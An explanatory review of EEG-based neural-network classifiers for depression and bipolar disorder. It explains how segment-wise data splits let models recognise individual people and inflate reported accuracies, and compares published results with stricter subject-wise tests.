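# EEG classifiers for depression and bipolar disorder, and what their failures teach about validating opaque AI systems

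## EEG recordings, psychiatric diagnoses and how a classifier is tested

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity as voltage changes at electrodes on the scalp. An EEG classifier for depression or bipolar disorder is a program that takes such a recording and returns a diagnosis. Since about 2010, researchers have trained many of these classifiers, often with neural networks, and have frequently reported accuracies above 95%. A neural network develops its rule during training, and its developers usually cannot state that rule afterwards. A high score is therefore hard to interpret when nobody knows what the classifier responds to. The same problem arises for any AI system that people judge by its outputs alone. EEG is a good place to study it because researchers have checked the early results in several ways.

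### What an EEG records

Nerve cells in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, respond to incoming signals with small voltage changes. The change in a single cell is too weak to detect from outside the skull. An electrode on the scalp can register the combined signal only because millions of cells lie in parallel and act in step, according to StatPearls' *Normal EEG Waveforms* (2025), an entry in an online medical reference. The combined signal tracks changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where they occur. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, a short review, puts the spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres even with many electrodes. Eye blinks and muscle activity also add voltages to the recording.

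Clinicians sort EEG waves mainly by frequency, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz), and name the ranges with Greek letters. StatPearls gives delta as 0.5–4 Hz, typical of deep sleep, and theta as 4–7 Hz, which appears with drowsiness. Alpha, at 8–12 Hz, is the normal background rhythm at the back of the head in a waking adult, and is strongest when the person relaxes with closed eyes. Beta runs from 13 to 30 Hz and gamma from 30 to 80 Hz. These borders are conventions. *EEG based Major Depressive disorder and Bipolar disorder detection using Neural Networks* (Yasin, Hussain and colleagues, 2020), a review of this field, ends gamma at 40 Hz.

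Many factors unrelated to mood affect these waves. Age and alertness change them, and most sedatives, including benzodiazepines, increase beta activity. This is a problem for studies in which patients, but not healthy volunteers, take medication. People also differ in skull thickness, brain anatomy and resting rhythms. According to *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), these differences give each person's EEG a signature strong enough to identify them.

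A recording session yields a few minutes of signal, which researchers then cut up. In the set-up of *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (2024), a study of other brain disorders, 19 electrodes each took 250 readings a second while the person rested for five minutes with open eyes. The researchers divided this into pieces of two seconds. Each piece, or segment, is a grid of 500 by 19 numbers, and one person supplies 150 of them. Other teams let the segments overlap. *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification* (2026) uses ten-second windows that each share half their length with the next, which would turn the same five minutes into 59 segments. (Many papers call a segment an "epoch", a word that in machine learning also means one full pass through the training data.)

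Researchers cut recordings into segments because neural networks need many examples, patients are expensive to recruit and record, and common network designs expect short inputs of fixed size. Cutting adds examples without adding people. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in their tutorial, *Model validation in machine learning*, that 600 segments from 30 people are still only 30 independent cases for any claim about new people.

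### The two diagnoses

Clinicians diagnose major depressive disorder by interview. Under DSM-5, the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the patient must have at least five of nine listed symptoms, including either depressed mood or loss of interest and pleasure. The other symptoms include guilt, fatigue, poor concentration, disturbed sleep and thoughts of suicide. The symptoms must last at least two weeks and impair the person's life, and the clinician must rule out any past episode of mania or hypomania. Two people can therefore both meet the criteria while sharing only one symptom, so it is far from obvious that the diagnosis should correspond to one pattern of brain activity.

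There is no objective test for depression, according to StatPearls' *Major Depressive Disorder* (2023), and doctors order blood tests only to exclude other causes. Questionnaires help with diagnosis. The PHQ-9, a common one, has nine items matching the DSM-5 symptoms and is scored from 0 to 27, with 10 or more suggesting possible depression. EEG researchers often use such questionnaires to select participants. The labels used to train a network are therefore clinicians' judgements or questionnaire scores, both of which are uncertain.

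Bipolar disorder adds episodes of mania or hypomania. In a manic episode, a person has extreme energy and a very high or irritable mood, sleeps little, and may spend recklessly or hold grandiose beliefs. Hypomania is a milder form that does not usually disrupt daily life. People with type I have had at least one manic episode, while those with type II have had hypomania and depression but never full mania. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Bipolar disorder* (2025) estimates that 37 million people live with the condition, about one in 200.

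Depressive episodes look much alike in the two disorders, and the manual uses the same criteria for both. The formal distinction depends entirely on whether the patient has ever had a manic, hypomanic or mixed episode, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinical distinctions in symptomatology and psychiatric comorbidities*. Patients do not report this history reliably. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Bipolar Disorder*, a person with type II disorder may remember hypomania as a productive period, or not at all, and may see a doctor only when depressed. Earlier studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that between 20.8% and 61.5% of bipolar patients had been diagnosed with major depression. In their own study, Wu and colleagues re-interviewed 1,463 patients whom trained psychiatrists at eight Chinese institutions had just diagnosed with major depression,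 using a structured interview that asks systematically about past mania. Based on that interview, 14.5% of them had bipolar disorder.

The error matters because the treatments differ. Doctors usually treat depression with antidepressants and bipolar disorder with long-term mood stabilisers such as lithium. Antidepressants given alone to someone with unrecognised bipolar disorder can set off mania or rapid cycling between episodes. Niktabe and Massoubre (2026), in *Distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression in general practice*, report that the correct diagnosis often takes more than ten years. An EEG test that separated the two disorders during a first depressive episode would therefore be useful. This would be harder than separating depressed patients from healthy volunteers, because the test would have to detect a trace of past or future episodes in the brain of someone whose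 present symptoms may be the same in both disorders.

### How a network learns from labelled segments

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. A common design for EEG is the convolutional network. Its first layer slides short filters along the signal and computes how well each stretch matches each filter. Later layers combine these matches into patterns over longer stretches of time, and the last layer turns the patterns into probabilities, such as 0.7 for "depressed" and 0.3 for "healthy".

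At first the network's weights are random, and so are its answers. Training compares each answer with the label and computes a penalty called the loss. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. An algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of segments, going through the whole training set many times.

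The loss in this procedure measures only how well the classifier predicts the labels, not whether it detects depression. Using any feature of the signal that correlates with the labels in the training data will therefore lower the loss, whether that feature comes from a disturbance of mood circuits, a sedative, or a loose electrode in the room where the hospital recorded its patients. When researchers choose the inputs by hand, such as the strength of alpha waves at two electrodes, they at least know what information the classifier can use. Deep networks are attractive because they can find patterns that nobody would have thought to specify, but for the same reason nobody has a list of the patterns they found. Researchers can inspect all the weights, but there are thousands or millions of them, with no explanation of what each one represents.

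### Training, validation and test data

A large network can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. Researchers therefore divide the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to make choices about the procedure, such as the number of layers or when to stop training, and measure the finished classifier on the test set. Baygin and colleagues want to reserve the word "test" for data that had no part in development.

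When a study has few participants, a single test set is very small, and the score depends heavily on who happens to be in it. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts, train the classifier on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. They then average the ten scores or pool the predictions.

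Suppose that a classifier gives one answer for each of 100 people. The counts here are invented:

| | Output "depressed" | Output "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with depression | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Healthy controls | 9 | 51 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (32 + 51)/100 = 83%. Sensitivity is the share of patients the classifier identifies, 32/40 = 80%. Specificity is the share of controls it correctly labels healthy, 51/60 = 85%. Accuracy by itself can mislead, since a program that printed "healthy" every time would reach 60% here with a sensitivity of zero. The share of flagged people who have the disorder also depends on how common it is in the group tested. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 80 people who are depressed and 135 who are not, so only 37% of those flagged would have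 the disorder.

All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the output counts as "depressed". Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient scores higher in three of the four possible patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

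Studies also differ in what they count. The table above counts people, but a network that takes in segments produces one answer per segment, and many papers report the share of segments it classified correctly. Researchers can get a result per person by averaging the probabilities over all of that person's segments.

### Leakage, splits and the unit of generalisation

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the training or design of a model and inflates its measured performance. It can go unnoticed. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* describes a contest to predict breast cancer in which one team found that the patients' ID numbers carried information about the disease, perhaps because the organisers had merged records from several institutions. A model that used those numbers would do well in the contest but would be useless in a clinic.

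In EEG research, leakage arises most directly from how researchers divide the segments between training and test sets. A segment-wise split assigns individual segments at random. With 150 segments per person and ten folds, each test segment then has on average about 135 segments from the same person in the training set. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's segments together in either the training set or the test set. In its extreme form, leave-one-subject-out, researchers train on everyone but one person, test on that person, and repeat until each person has been tested.

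A segment-wise split is easy to pass for two reasons. First, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that segments recorded moments apart share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the general state of the brain. Overlapping segments also share some of the same readings. Second, in diagnosis, all of a patient's segments are labelled "depressed" and all of a control's are labelled "healthy", so a network that can identify the person can give the right answer by recalling that person's label. This problem, called identity confounding, is less of a danger for a seizure detector, because one person's recording contains segments with and without seizures, and identifying the person does not determine the label. A high score under a segment-wise split neither proves nor rules out that a network relied on identity. Relying on identity would not work for a new patient,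 because the network has not learned that person's label.

The unit of generalisation is the kind of thing that must be new in the test for the result to support the claim. A test should estimate the classifier's expected loss, which in the notation of Baygin and colleagues is R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where f is the classifier, X a recording, Y the true diagnosis, and the average runs over the cases on which the classifier will be used. A test score is an average over a sample, and it estimates R(f) only if the sample resembles those cases. For a diagnostic tool, those cases are people whose recordings were not used in training. A segment-wise test includes people whose recordings were used in training, so it estimates a different quantity. More folds or repetitions make that estimate steadier, which may make it seem more credible, but they do not turn it into an estimate of R(f).

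The right unit for splitting the data depends on the claim being tested. A device meant to follow one known patient from week to week can be trained on that patient's recordings, provided it is tested on later sessions and not on neighbouring seconds. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs a subject-wise test. To show that the tool works at a new hospital, a study must test it on recordings from at least one hospital that played no part in training. A study that puts patients from all its hospitals in both the training and test sets cannot support that claim, even if no individual patient appears in both.

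## What the published depression and bipolar classifiers reported

Yasin and colleagues reviewed papers from January 2010 to May 2020 in which a neural network diagnosed depression or bipolar disorder from EEG. The samples ranged from one person to about 200, with a median of 30.

Their table of depression results has 47 rows, but ten of these repeat a paper that appears elsewhere in the table. That leaves 37 papers, 33 of them with an accuracy. Each paper's best accuracy falls between 70% and 99.5%, and ten papers exceed 95%. The highest figures tend to come from small samples. Four of those ten papers had 15 patients and 15 controls, and two had 30 of each. The two largest samples, with 213 and 178 people, gave 72.56% and 78.24%. Sample size may not explain these lower figures, since both teams recorded from only three electrodes on the forehead, and another study with 116 people reported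 95%. The table also mixes different tasks, as one paper deals with stress in workers and another predicts which patients will respond to magnetic brain stimulation.

Yasin and colleagues warned that such small samples make it hard to judge how exact or significant the results are, but they also wrote that an accuracy of 98.11%, from a study of 30 people, showed "unlimited potential". They recommended public datasets with standard protocols, more deep learning, better noise removal, combining EEG with other kinds of data, and networks whose results physicians can interpret. They made no recommendation about how to divide people between training and test sets, and their accuracy table has no column showing how each study did this.

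### Two depression classifiers in detail

Acharya and colleagues (2018) recorded EEG from 15 depressed patients and 15 controls, aged 20 to 50, using one pair of electrodes over each half of the brain. They fed the signal directly to a 13-layer convolutional network, which learned its own features. Signals from the right half gave better results than those from the left. Yasin and colleagues report the network's accuracy as 93.5% in their text and 95.49% in their table.

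*Decision support system for major depression detection* (Loh, Ooi and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 34 patients and 30 controls from a Malaysian hospital. Each person sat for five minutes with eyes closed, five with eyes open, and ten while responding to targets on a screen. The team turned the recordings into 3,600 spectrograms, about 56 per person, which show how strong each frequency is at each moment. Their network has only two convolutional layers, but these feed 577,152 numbers into a layer of 512 units, which requires about 295 million weights.

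They trained the network on 60% of the images, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. It got three of the 720 test images wrong, which gives the accuracy of 99.58%. Loh and colleagues took the network's similar performance on the training, validation and test images as a sign that it generalises well. That would follow if the test images came from new people, but the paper describes a split by image. If the team assigned images at random, each person had about 34 images in the training set and 11 in the test set, so a network that had only learned to recognise the 64 people would also do about equally well on both.

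Loh and colleagues also tried ten-fold cross-validation. Its F1-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive outputs that are correct, was slightly lower than the single split's (99.21% against 99.55%). They concluded that the single split might be the better validation strategy. But a higher score is no evidence of that, because the better strategy is the one whose score is closer to the performance on new patients. They were more careful about clinical use, and asked for validation on a more diverse database first.

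### The same recordings in many papers

Wajid Mumtaz collected the recordings of these 64 people and made them public, and many researchers besides Loh and colleagues have used them. Loh and colleagues list two earlier studies by Mumtaz's team with 34 patients and 30 controls, which reported 87.5% and 98.4%, and one by Mahato and Paul, which reported 88.33%. An earlier paper by Mahato and Paul, included in the review by Yasin and colleagues, reported 93.33% with the same numbers of people from the same hospital. Mumtaz and Qayyum (2019) used 33 of the patients and the 30 controls, and reported 98.32% with a convolutional network. *Predicting Depression Therapy Outcomes Using EEG-Derived Amplitude Polar Maps* (2025) uses the patients' recordings, cut into 588 segments of 15 seconds, to predict who would respond to antidepressants.

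Diagnostic accuracies on this collection range from 87.5% to 99.58%. The patients, diagnoses and equipment are essentially the same, so the spread must come from the inputs, models, testing methods and chance. The spread shouldn't be read as progress in detecting depression until differences in testing have been ruled out as the cause.

A still smaller sample size, 15 patients and 15 controls, recurs even more often. Five of the 22 studies with hand-designed features in the survey by Loh and colleagues use it, with accuracies from 94.3% to 99.58%. Acharya and colleagues also used it for their network, as did Ay and colleagues (2019) for a hybrid network that reached 99.12%. *Automated detection and screening of depression* uses it too and reports 99.26%. Several of these papers share authors, and most of them probably analyse the same 30 people.

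Researchers reuse datasets because they have few to choose from. Yasin and colleagues found that most groups kept their recordings private for confidentiality. Their list of public depression datasets is short, and some entries have no EEG, such as Depresjon, which measures body movement. The Healthy Brain Network is large, but its participants are between 5 and 21 years old. PREDICT offers resting EEG from 46 people with high depression scores. Many teams now use MODMA, a later collection from Lanzhou University in China. Its main EEG part has 24 patients and 29 controls.

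Teams that work on the same recordings can compare their methods directly, and outsiders can repeat the analysis with a different split. But the results are no longer independent. If the patients in a collection happen to differ from the controls in age, sleepiness or medication, every classifier trained on it can exploit that difference, and ten papers with high accuracies may all reflect it. When dozens of teams try out networks on the same 64 people and publish the ones that work best, they are also collectively selecting models on the test data, even if each team keeps its own test set apart. One new group of patients would test the claim that EEG reveals depression better than another ten papers on the old group.

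### Bipolar disorder

There is much less evidence on bipolar disorder. Yasin and colleagues found no public EEG dataset for it, and their table of bipolar results lists only seven studies. Three of the seven do not belong there, because one compares people with opioid use disorder to healthy controls, as its title shows, and two compare depressed patients to healthy controls. For a fourth, on bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, the review gives no recording device, electrodes or filter.

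The highest figure in the table, 98.75%, comes from one of the misplaced depression studies. The review presents it as a study that tells manic from depressive periods, and the text and the table attribute the figure to different networks. Puthankattil and Joseph (2017), in *Half-wave segment feature extraction of EEG signals of patients with depression*, recorded 30 patients with depression and 30 controls, but no bipolar group. They compared an ordinary feedforward network with a probabilistic network, which classifies a recording by its similarity to stored training examples. The feedforward network reached 100% with one set of features and 98.75% with another, while the probabilistic network reached 58.75% and 46.5%. The confusion with bipolar disorder may come from the word "bipolar", which in EEG also describes a recording of the voltage between two electrodes on the scalp.

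Of the remaining studies, one addresses the question that matters most to a clinician, whether a patient's depression is bipolar or unipolar, meaning without any history of mania. In *Artificial intelligence approach to classify unipolar and bipolar depressive disorders*, Erguzel, Hizli Sayar and Tarhan (2015) tried to separate 31 patients with bipolar depression from 58 with unipolar depression. They chose the inputs to a neural network with one hidden layer using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move step by step towards the best ones found so far. The network's accuracy was 89.89%. Labelling every patient unipolar would have been 65% accurate. A Turkish thesis, *Bipolar ve unipolar bozuklukların uygun biyobelirteç kullanarak makine öğrenme yöntemleri ile sınıflandırılması*, reports 94.44% for groups of exactly the same size, using a different search algorithm.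 These are presumably the same patients, so the thesis hardly counts as a replication.

Khaleghi and colleagues (2015) tried to distinguish 18 adolescents with type I bipolar disorder from 20 with type II. They tested four feature-selection methods, and a neural network with five hidden units reached 91.83% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show whether EEG can distinguish bipolar disorder from depression, because everyone in the study had bipolar disorder.

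Erguzel also studied the first question with different colleagues and patients. *A Wrapper-Based Approach For Feature Selection And Disorder Classification* (Erguzel, Tas and Cebi, 2015) compared 46 bipolar and 55 depressed patients using coherence, which measures how steadily the signals at two electrodes keep in step. It used nested cross-validation, which chooses features and settings without using the test data, and reached 80.19% accuracy, with an AUC of 0.793. The ten-point gap between the two studies is in the direction one would expect from a stricter test, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute it to the test.

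Researchers have since applied deep learning to bipolar disorder as well. *The Deep Learning Method Differentiates Patients With Bipolar Disorder From Controls* (2024) reports "high accuracy" in its full title, but it again compares patients with controls. A doctor who sees a depressed patient already knows that the patient is unwell and needs to tell bipolar disorder from unipolar depression, which this comparison doesn't test.

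### Patients who had never taken medication

*Machine learning–based differentiation of major depressive disorder and bipolar disorder* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful of these studies and one of the newest. The team recorded 92 patients at their first visit to a Korean hospital, before any of them had taken psychiatric medication. Twenty-six were diagnosed with bipolar disorder at the start, and all of these were in a depressive episode during the recording. The other 66 were diagnosed with major depression, and the team followed them for about three years. In that time 50 kept their diagnosis, while 16 turned out to have type II bipolar disorder that nobody had recognised at the time of the recording.

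The researchers described each recording by its entropy, a measure of irregularity. To compute sample entropy, they looked for pairs of two-reading stretches of signal that matched within a tolerance, then counted how many pairs still matched when each stretch was extended by one reading. The entropy is −ln(A/B), where B is the number of pairs that matched at first and A is the number that still matched after the extension. If 60% still match, the entropy is 0.51, and if 20% do, it is 1.61. Averaging neighbouring readings before the calculation shifts the measure towards slower rhythms. Making the same comparison between two electrodes measures how predictably their signals go together. These calculations gave 45 numbers per patient. Each patient's numbers formed a single row, so no patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

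The team then ran nested cross-validation with seven families of classifiers. The best classifier separated the 50 patients with stable depression from the 42 on the bipolar spectrum (those diagnosed at the start and those who converted) with 71.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.758. Ten repetitions with different random seeds gave a mean AUC of 0.757. The team picked the best family by its scores on the outer test data, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

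This classifier also used the patient's score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about the severity of depression. EEG alone gave an AUC of 0.667. The questionnaire helps because the patients with a bipolar diagnosis at the start were less depressed than the others (a mean of 35 points against 50), but that difference may be specific to this hospital's patients. When the team left the converters out and compared stable depression with diagnosed bipolar disorder, the combined classifier reached an AUC of 0.832, against 0.670 for EEG alone and 0.698 for the questionnaire alone. EEG therefore seems to add some information here. However, the classifier combines two weak predictors and the smaller group had only 26 people, so the result needs to be replicated in new patients before anyone relies on it.

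Performance was weakest on the most clinically useful task, identifying future converters among patients with the same initial diagnosis. Using EEG only, the main analysis gave an AUC of 0.661, but the mean across the ten seeds was 0.573, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Hwang and colleagues proposed the entropy measures only as candidates for supplementing a clinical diagnosis, noted that they had no external cohort, and called for larger prospective studies at several sites.

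### The results side by side

The table gives the main figures. A dash means that Yasin and colleagues, who supply most of the details for that row, do not describe the split.

| Study | Groups | People | Model | Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues (2018) | Depression, controls | 15, 15 | 13-layer convolutional network | – | 95.49% |
| Mumtaz and Qayyum (2019) | Depression, controls | 33, 30 | Convolutional network | – | 98.32% |
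| Loh and colleagues | Depression, controls | 34, 30 | Convolutional network on spectrograms | By image | 99.58% |
| Puthankattil and Joseph | Depression, controls | 30, 30 | Feedforward network | – | 98.75% and 100% |
| Khaleghi and colleagues (2015) | Bipolar I, bipolar II | 18, 20 | Feedforward network | – | 91.83% |
| Erguzel, Hizli Sayar and Tarhan | Unipolar, bipolar | 58, 31 | Feedforward network | – | 89.89% |
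| Erguzel, Tas and Cebi | Unipolar, bipolar | 55, 46 | Classifier on coherence measures | Nested cross-validation | 80.19% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Stable depression, bipolar spectrum | 50, 42 | Support vector machine (EEG and questionnaire) | Nested cross-validation, by person | 71.7% |

The studies at the top of the table had the easier task of telling ill people from healthy ones, and they differ from the others in nearly everything else. The last column therefore can't be used to rank the methods or to show that strict testing lowers scores by 20 points or more.

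Simple arithmetic does reveal something about what the authors counted. If a classifier gives one answer per person, its accuracy must be a whole number divided by the number of people. The figure of 89.89% is 80 out of 89, 80.19% is 81 out of 101 with the last digit cut off, and 71.7% is 66 out of 92. These three fit a count of patients. With 30 people, however, an accuracy can be 93.33% or 96.67% but nothing in between, so 95.49% must be a share of segments or an average over several runs. The same goes for 98.75% with 60 people and 99.58% with 64. Most of the figures near 100% in this literature look like this, and a reader who takes them for the share of patients diagnosed correctly has misread them. (A count of patients is still no proof of a clean test, because a team can also choose its features on the full dataset.)

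The newest systematic review, *Towards Improved Machine Learning Models for Adult-onset Psychiatric Disorders Classification* (Szponar, Gmaj and colleagues, 2026), comes from Jan Kamiński's group in Warsaw. It covers studies that used resting EEG to classify psychiatric disorders, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. It found that neural networks outperform older methods, especially on raw data, and that combining different types of features raises accuracy. For depression, the most useful features were connectivity between regions, the alpha and beta bands, and activity at the front of the head. According to BrainCity's announcement of the paper, *New Systematic Review*, networks with attention mechanisms and hybrids of convolutional and recurrent networks did best. Filtering out power-line hum seemed to help, while other methods of removing artifacts had no significant effect.

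Szponar and colleagues also stress adequate sample sizes and subject-wise validation, which the 2020 recommendations left out. A large network is better at memorising individuals than a simple classifier with a few hand-picked features. If many of the underlying studies split their data by segment, as the experiments in the next section give reason to suspect, some of the advantage they found for neural networks could come from recognising people. They also found no benefit from removing eye and muscle artifacts, perhaps because networks cope well with artifacts, or perhaps because some networks use artifacts that differ between the groups.

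A study of this kind can show, at most, that two groups in one sample differ in their EEG in a way that carries over to other members of that sample. To show this, researchers have to hold out whole people and make their choices without the test data. Even then, the difference could come from the disorder, from medication or from the way the hospital recruited its controls. A study that splits the data by segment does not establish even that such a difference exists. If 64 people were labelled "depressed" or "healthy" by coin toss, a network that could recognise each person from a few seconds of EEG would learn those labels too, and would score close to 100% on the remaining segments.

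## Experiments that change only how the data are split

A network can learn coin-toss labels only if a few seconds of EEG are enough to tell people apart, and Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) showed in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* that they are. They cut the Malaysian depression recordings, which many published classifiers use, into two-second segments and described each segment by the strength of its frequency bands. They then trained a classifier on 70% of each person's segments to identify whose they were. On the remaining segments, it picked the right person out of 63 about 94% of the time, compared with less than 2% for guessing.

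This signature lasts for months. In another dataset, 15 people attended four sessions over 199 days. A classifier trained on the first session identified the right person for 75% of the segments from the last session, compared with 98.7% within the first session and 6.7% by chance. Differences between people accounted for 70% of the variance in the features, and differences between sessions for 2.4%. Ugail, Wirt and Howard did not remove artifacts, so part of the signature may come from muscle tension or the fit of the cap, but a classifier can use it whatever its source.

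### From recognising a person to giving a diagnosis

Under a segment-wise split, the training set contains labelled segments from nearly everyone in the test set. If one person's segments resemble each other more than patients resemble other patients, the easiest way for a model to lower the loss is to learn to recognise each person's segments and give them that person's label. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) plotted segments from three schizophrenia datasets by similarity and found that each person's segments formed a tight cluster, while patients and controls overlapped. A test segment that falls in the cluster of the person it came from gets that person's label. A new patient has no cluster in the training data, so the model gives the label of whichever participants the patient resembles.

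To see the size of the effect, suppose a researcher records 40 people, labels each one "depressed" or "healthy" by tossing a coin, and cuts each recording into 60 segments, 2,400 in all. The model only finds the person in the training set whom a segment most resembles and outputs that person's label.

In ten-fold segment-wise cross-validation, each test segment has about 53 segments from the same person in the training set. If the model matches 95% of test segments to the right person, it labels all of those correctly and half of the rest correctly by chance, so its accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%. A subject-wise test uses the same recordings, labels and model, but leaves all 60 of the person's segments out of the training set. The model can then only match them to other people, whose labels were decided by separate coin tosses, so its accuracy is 50% on average.

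Even imperfect recognition of individuals can produce a high segment-wise score. A convolutional network described by Li and colleagues identified the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases. At that rate, the score would be 81% if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Researchers can run this experiment on real data by shuffling the labels. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, proposed this as a test for identity confounding and applied it to digital recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. They reassign the diagnoses at random among the participants, giving all of a person's records the same label. Then they train and score the model again with the original split, and repeat this many times. Because the new labels are unrelated to the disease, an average AUC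 above 0.5 must come from the model recognising people.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the same method to movement data. Its classifiers identified every participant without error when trained on a record-wise split, the equivalent of a segment-wise one. Shuffling the diagnoses person by person then confirmed that participant identity was inflating the scores.

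A positive result in such a test shows that recognition could produce a high score, but not that a model trained on the true labels used nothing else. Li and colleagues note that models rarely rely on identity alone, since they often do better than chance on people who weren't in the training data. Researchers have to test a model on new people to find out how much of its score would remain.

### Depression: two questions put to the same recordings

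In *Validation-Aware Retrospective EEG Treatment-Response Modelling Using Chaotic Pattern of Prime Numbers Features*, Akbari, Mete and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of testing while keeping the recordings, the type of features and the type of classifier the same. All their participants were depressed, and the task was to predict from a recording made before treatment who would respond to it. This problem has the same structure as diagnosing depression, because each person has one label.

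One group was 30 patients from the Malaysian collection, who later took SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Two other groups, of 15 and 46 patients at Atieh Hospital, had repetitive magnetic stimulation of the brain. The team cut the recordings into 15-second segments, about 19 per person. For each electrode, they sampled the signal at irregular intervals set by the prime numbers and counted how often each of 32 short patterns occurred.

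Their classifier was a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new segment by majority vote among the five training segments most similar to it. Under a segment-wise split, many of those five are likely to come from the same person as the new segment, so the method closely resembles the invented model above.

The first row of the table gives the accuracy of a program that always outputs the more common answer. The segment-wise rows give the share of segments classified correctly. The subject-wise rows give the share of people classified correctly when each person's classification is decided by a majority vote over their segments.

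| Test | 30 patients, SSRIs | 15 patients, stimulation | 46 patients, stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Segment-wise, 80/20 split, mean of repeated runs | 98.36% | 99.67% | 99.51% |
| Segment-wise, ten-fold | 98.79% | 99.32% | 99.42% |
| Segment-wise, nested | 98.27% | 100.00% | 99.65% |
| Subject-wise, groups of people held out | 56.67% | 73.33% | 52.17% |
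| Subject-wise, one person held out | 53.33% | 80.00% | 54.35% |
| Subject-wise, groups held out, nested | 53.33% | 80.00% | 54.35% |
| Subject-wise, one person held out, nested | 50.00% | 73.33% | 47.83% |

In the strictest test (the last row), the classifier scored lower than the program that ignores the EEG in two of the three groups. In the other group, it got 11 of 15 people right, two more than that program, by predicting a response for 13 of them. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck.

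Researchers often treat nested cross-validation as a mark of rigour. In the nested segment-wise test, Akbari and colleagues chose the features and their number without using the test segments, and accuracy stayed above 98%. Nesting keeps the test segments from influencing these choices, but it does not stop segments from the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets.

Akbari and colleagues take the segment-wise scores as a sign that their features capture strong structure in the data. They report that these features beat ordinary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the signal, by 11 to 30 percentage points. But the features may simply identify each person better. The comparison was made only under the segment-wise split, so it doesn't show whether the features work better for new patients. A team that uses segment-wise scores to develop features will tend to select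 the ones that identify people best.

Their results also cast doubt on earlier work. They list four studies that predicted drug response in the Malaysian patients with accuracies from 91.6% to 99.9%. They could not clearly establish that any of the four had kept each person's data on one side of the split.

The drop on these recordings is much smaller for diagnosis itself. Ugail, Wirt and Howard trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability, to separate 33 patients from 30 controls. Its AUC, scored by segment, fell from 0.9996 with a segment-wise split to 0.939 with a subject-wise split. When they averaged the outputs for each person, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.959.

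As a control, they trained a model only to identify people, without any diagnoses, and then looked up the diagnosis of each person it named. Its AUC was also 1.000. A model that has learned nothing about depression can therefore match a perfect diagnostic score under a segment-wise split, even when, as here, the data contain information about depression.

Both studies used the Malaysian collection, and both had close to perfect segment-wise results. On new people, the classifier of treatment response did no better than chance, while the classifier of depression still did well. The studies used different features and models, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a reader who saw only the segment-wise results could not have told which of the two, depression or treatment response, could be predicted from the recordings in new people.

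The leaky score also looked more reliable. Across ten repetitions, the segment-wise AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the subject-wise AUC. Changing which segments are held out makes little difference when every test person is also in the training set, but holding out whole people makes the result depend on which people are chosen.

### Alzheimer's disease and seizures

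*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, by Brookshire and colleagues, contains the largest drop in accuracy on a diagnostic task. The team compared 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease with 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. They used a convolutional network from an earlier publication without changing its design. Its accuracy was 99.8% when they split the data by segment and 53.0% when they split it by person, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

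The patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, and age affects the EEG, so even a network that detected only age should have had something to work with. It found nothing that carried over to new people. The result doesn't mean that EEG contains no trace of Alzheimer's disease, because Brookshire and colleagues did not tune the network and trained it for a fixed 70 passes through the data. Another network might have done better. What the experiment does show is that an accuracy of 99.8% is possible with a network that is useless for new patients. (Most of the team worked for SPARK Neuro, a company that develops diagnostic aids for neurodegenerative disease and funded the study. It therefore has an interest in how people judge competing methods, but the team published the code for its networks.)

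Their second experiment removed the identity shortcut. They trained a network to classify 1.5-second segments of recordings from 14 people with epilepsy as seizure or non-seizure. They took equal amounts of each from every patient, so recognizing the patient did not help the network guess the label. Accuracy still fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when the split changed.

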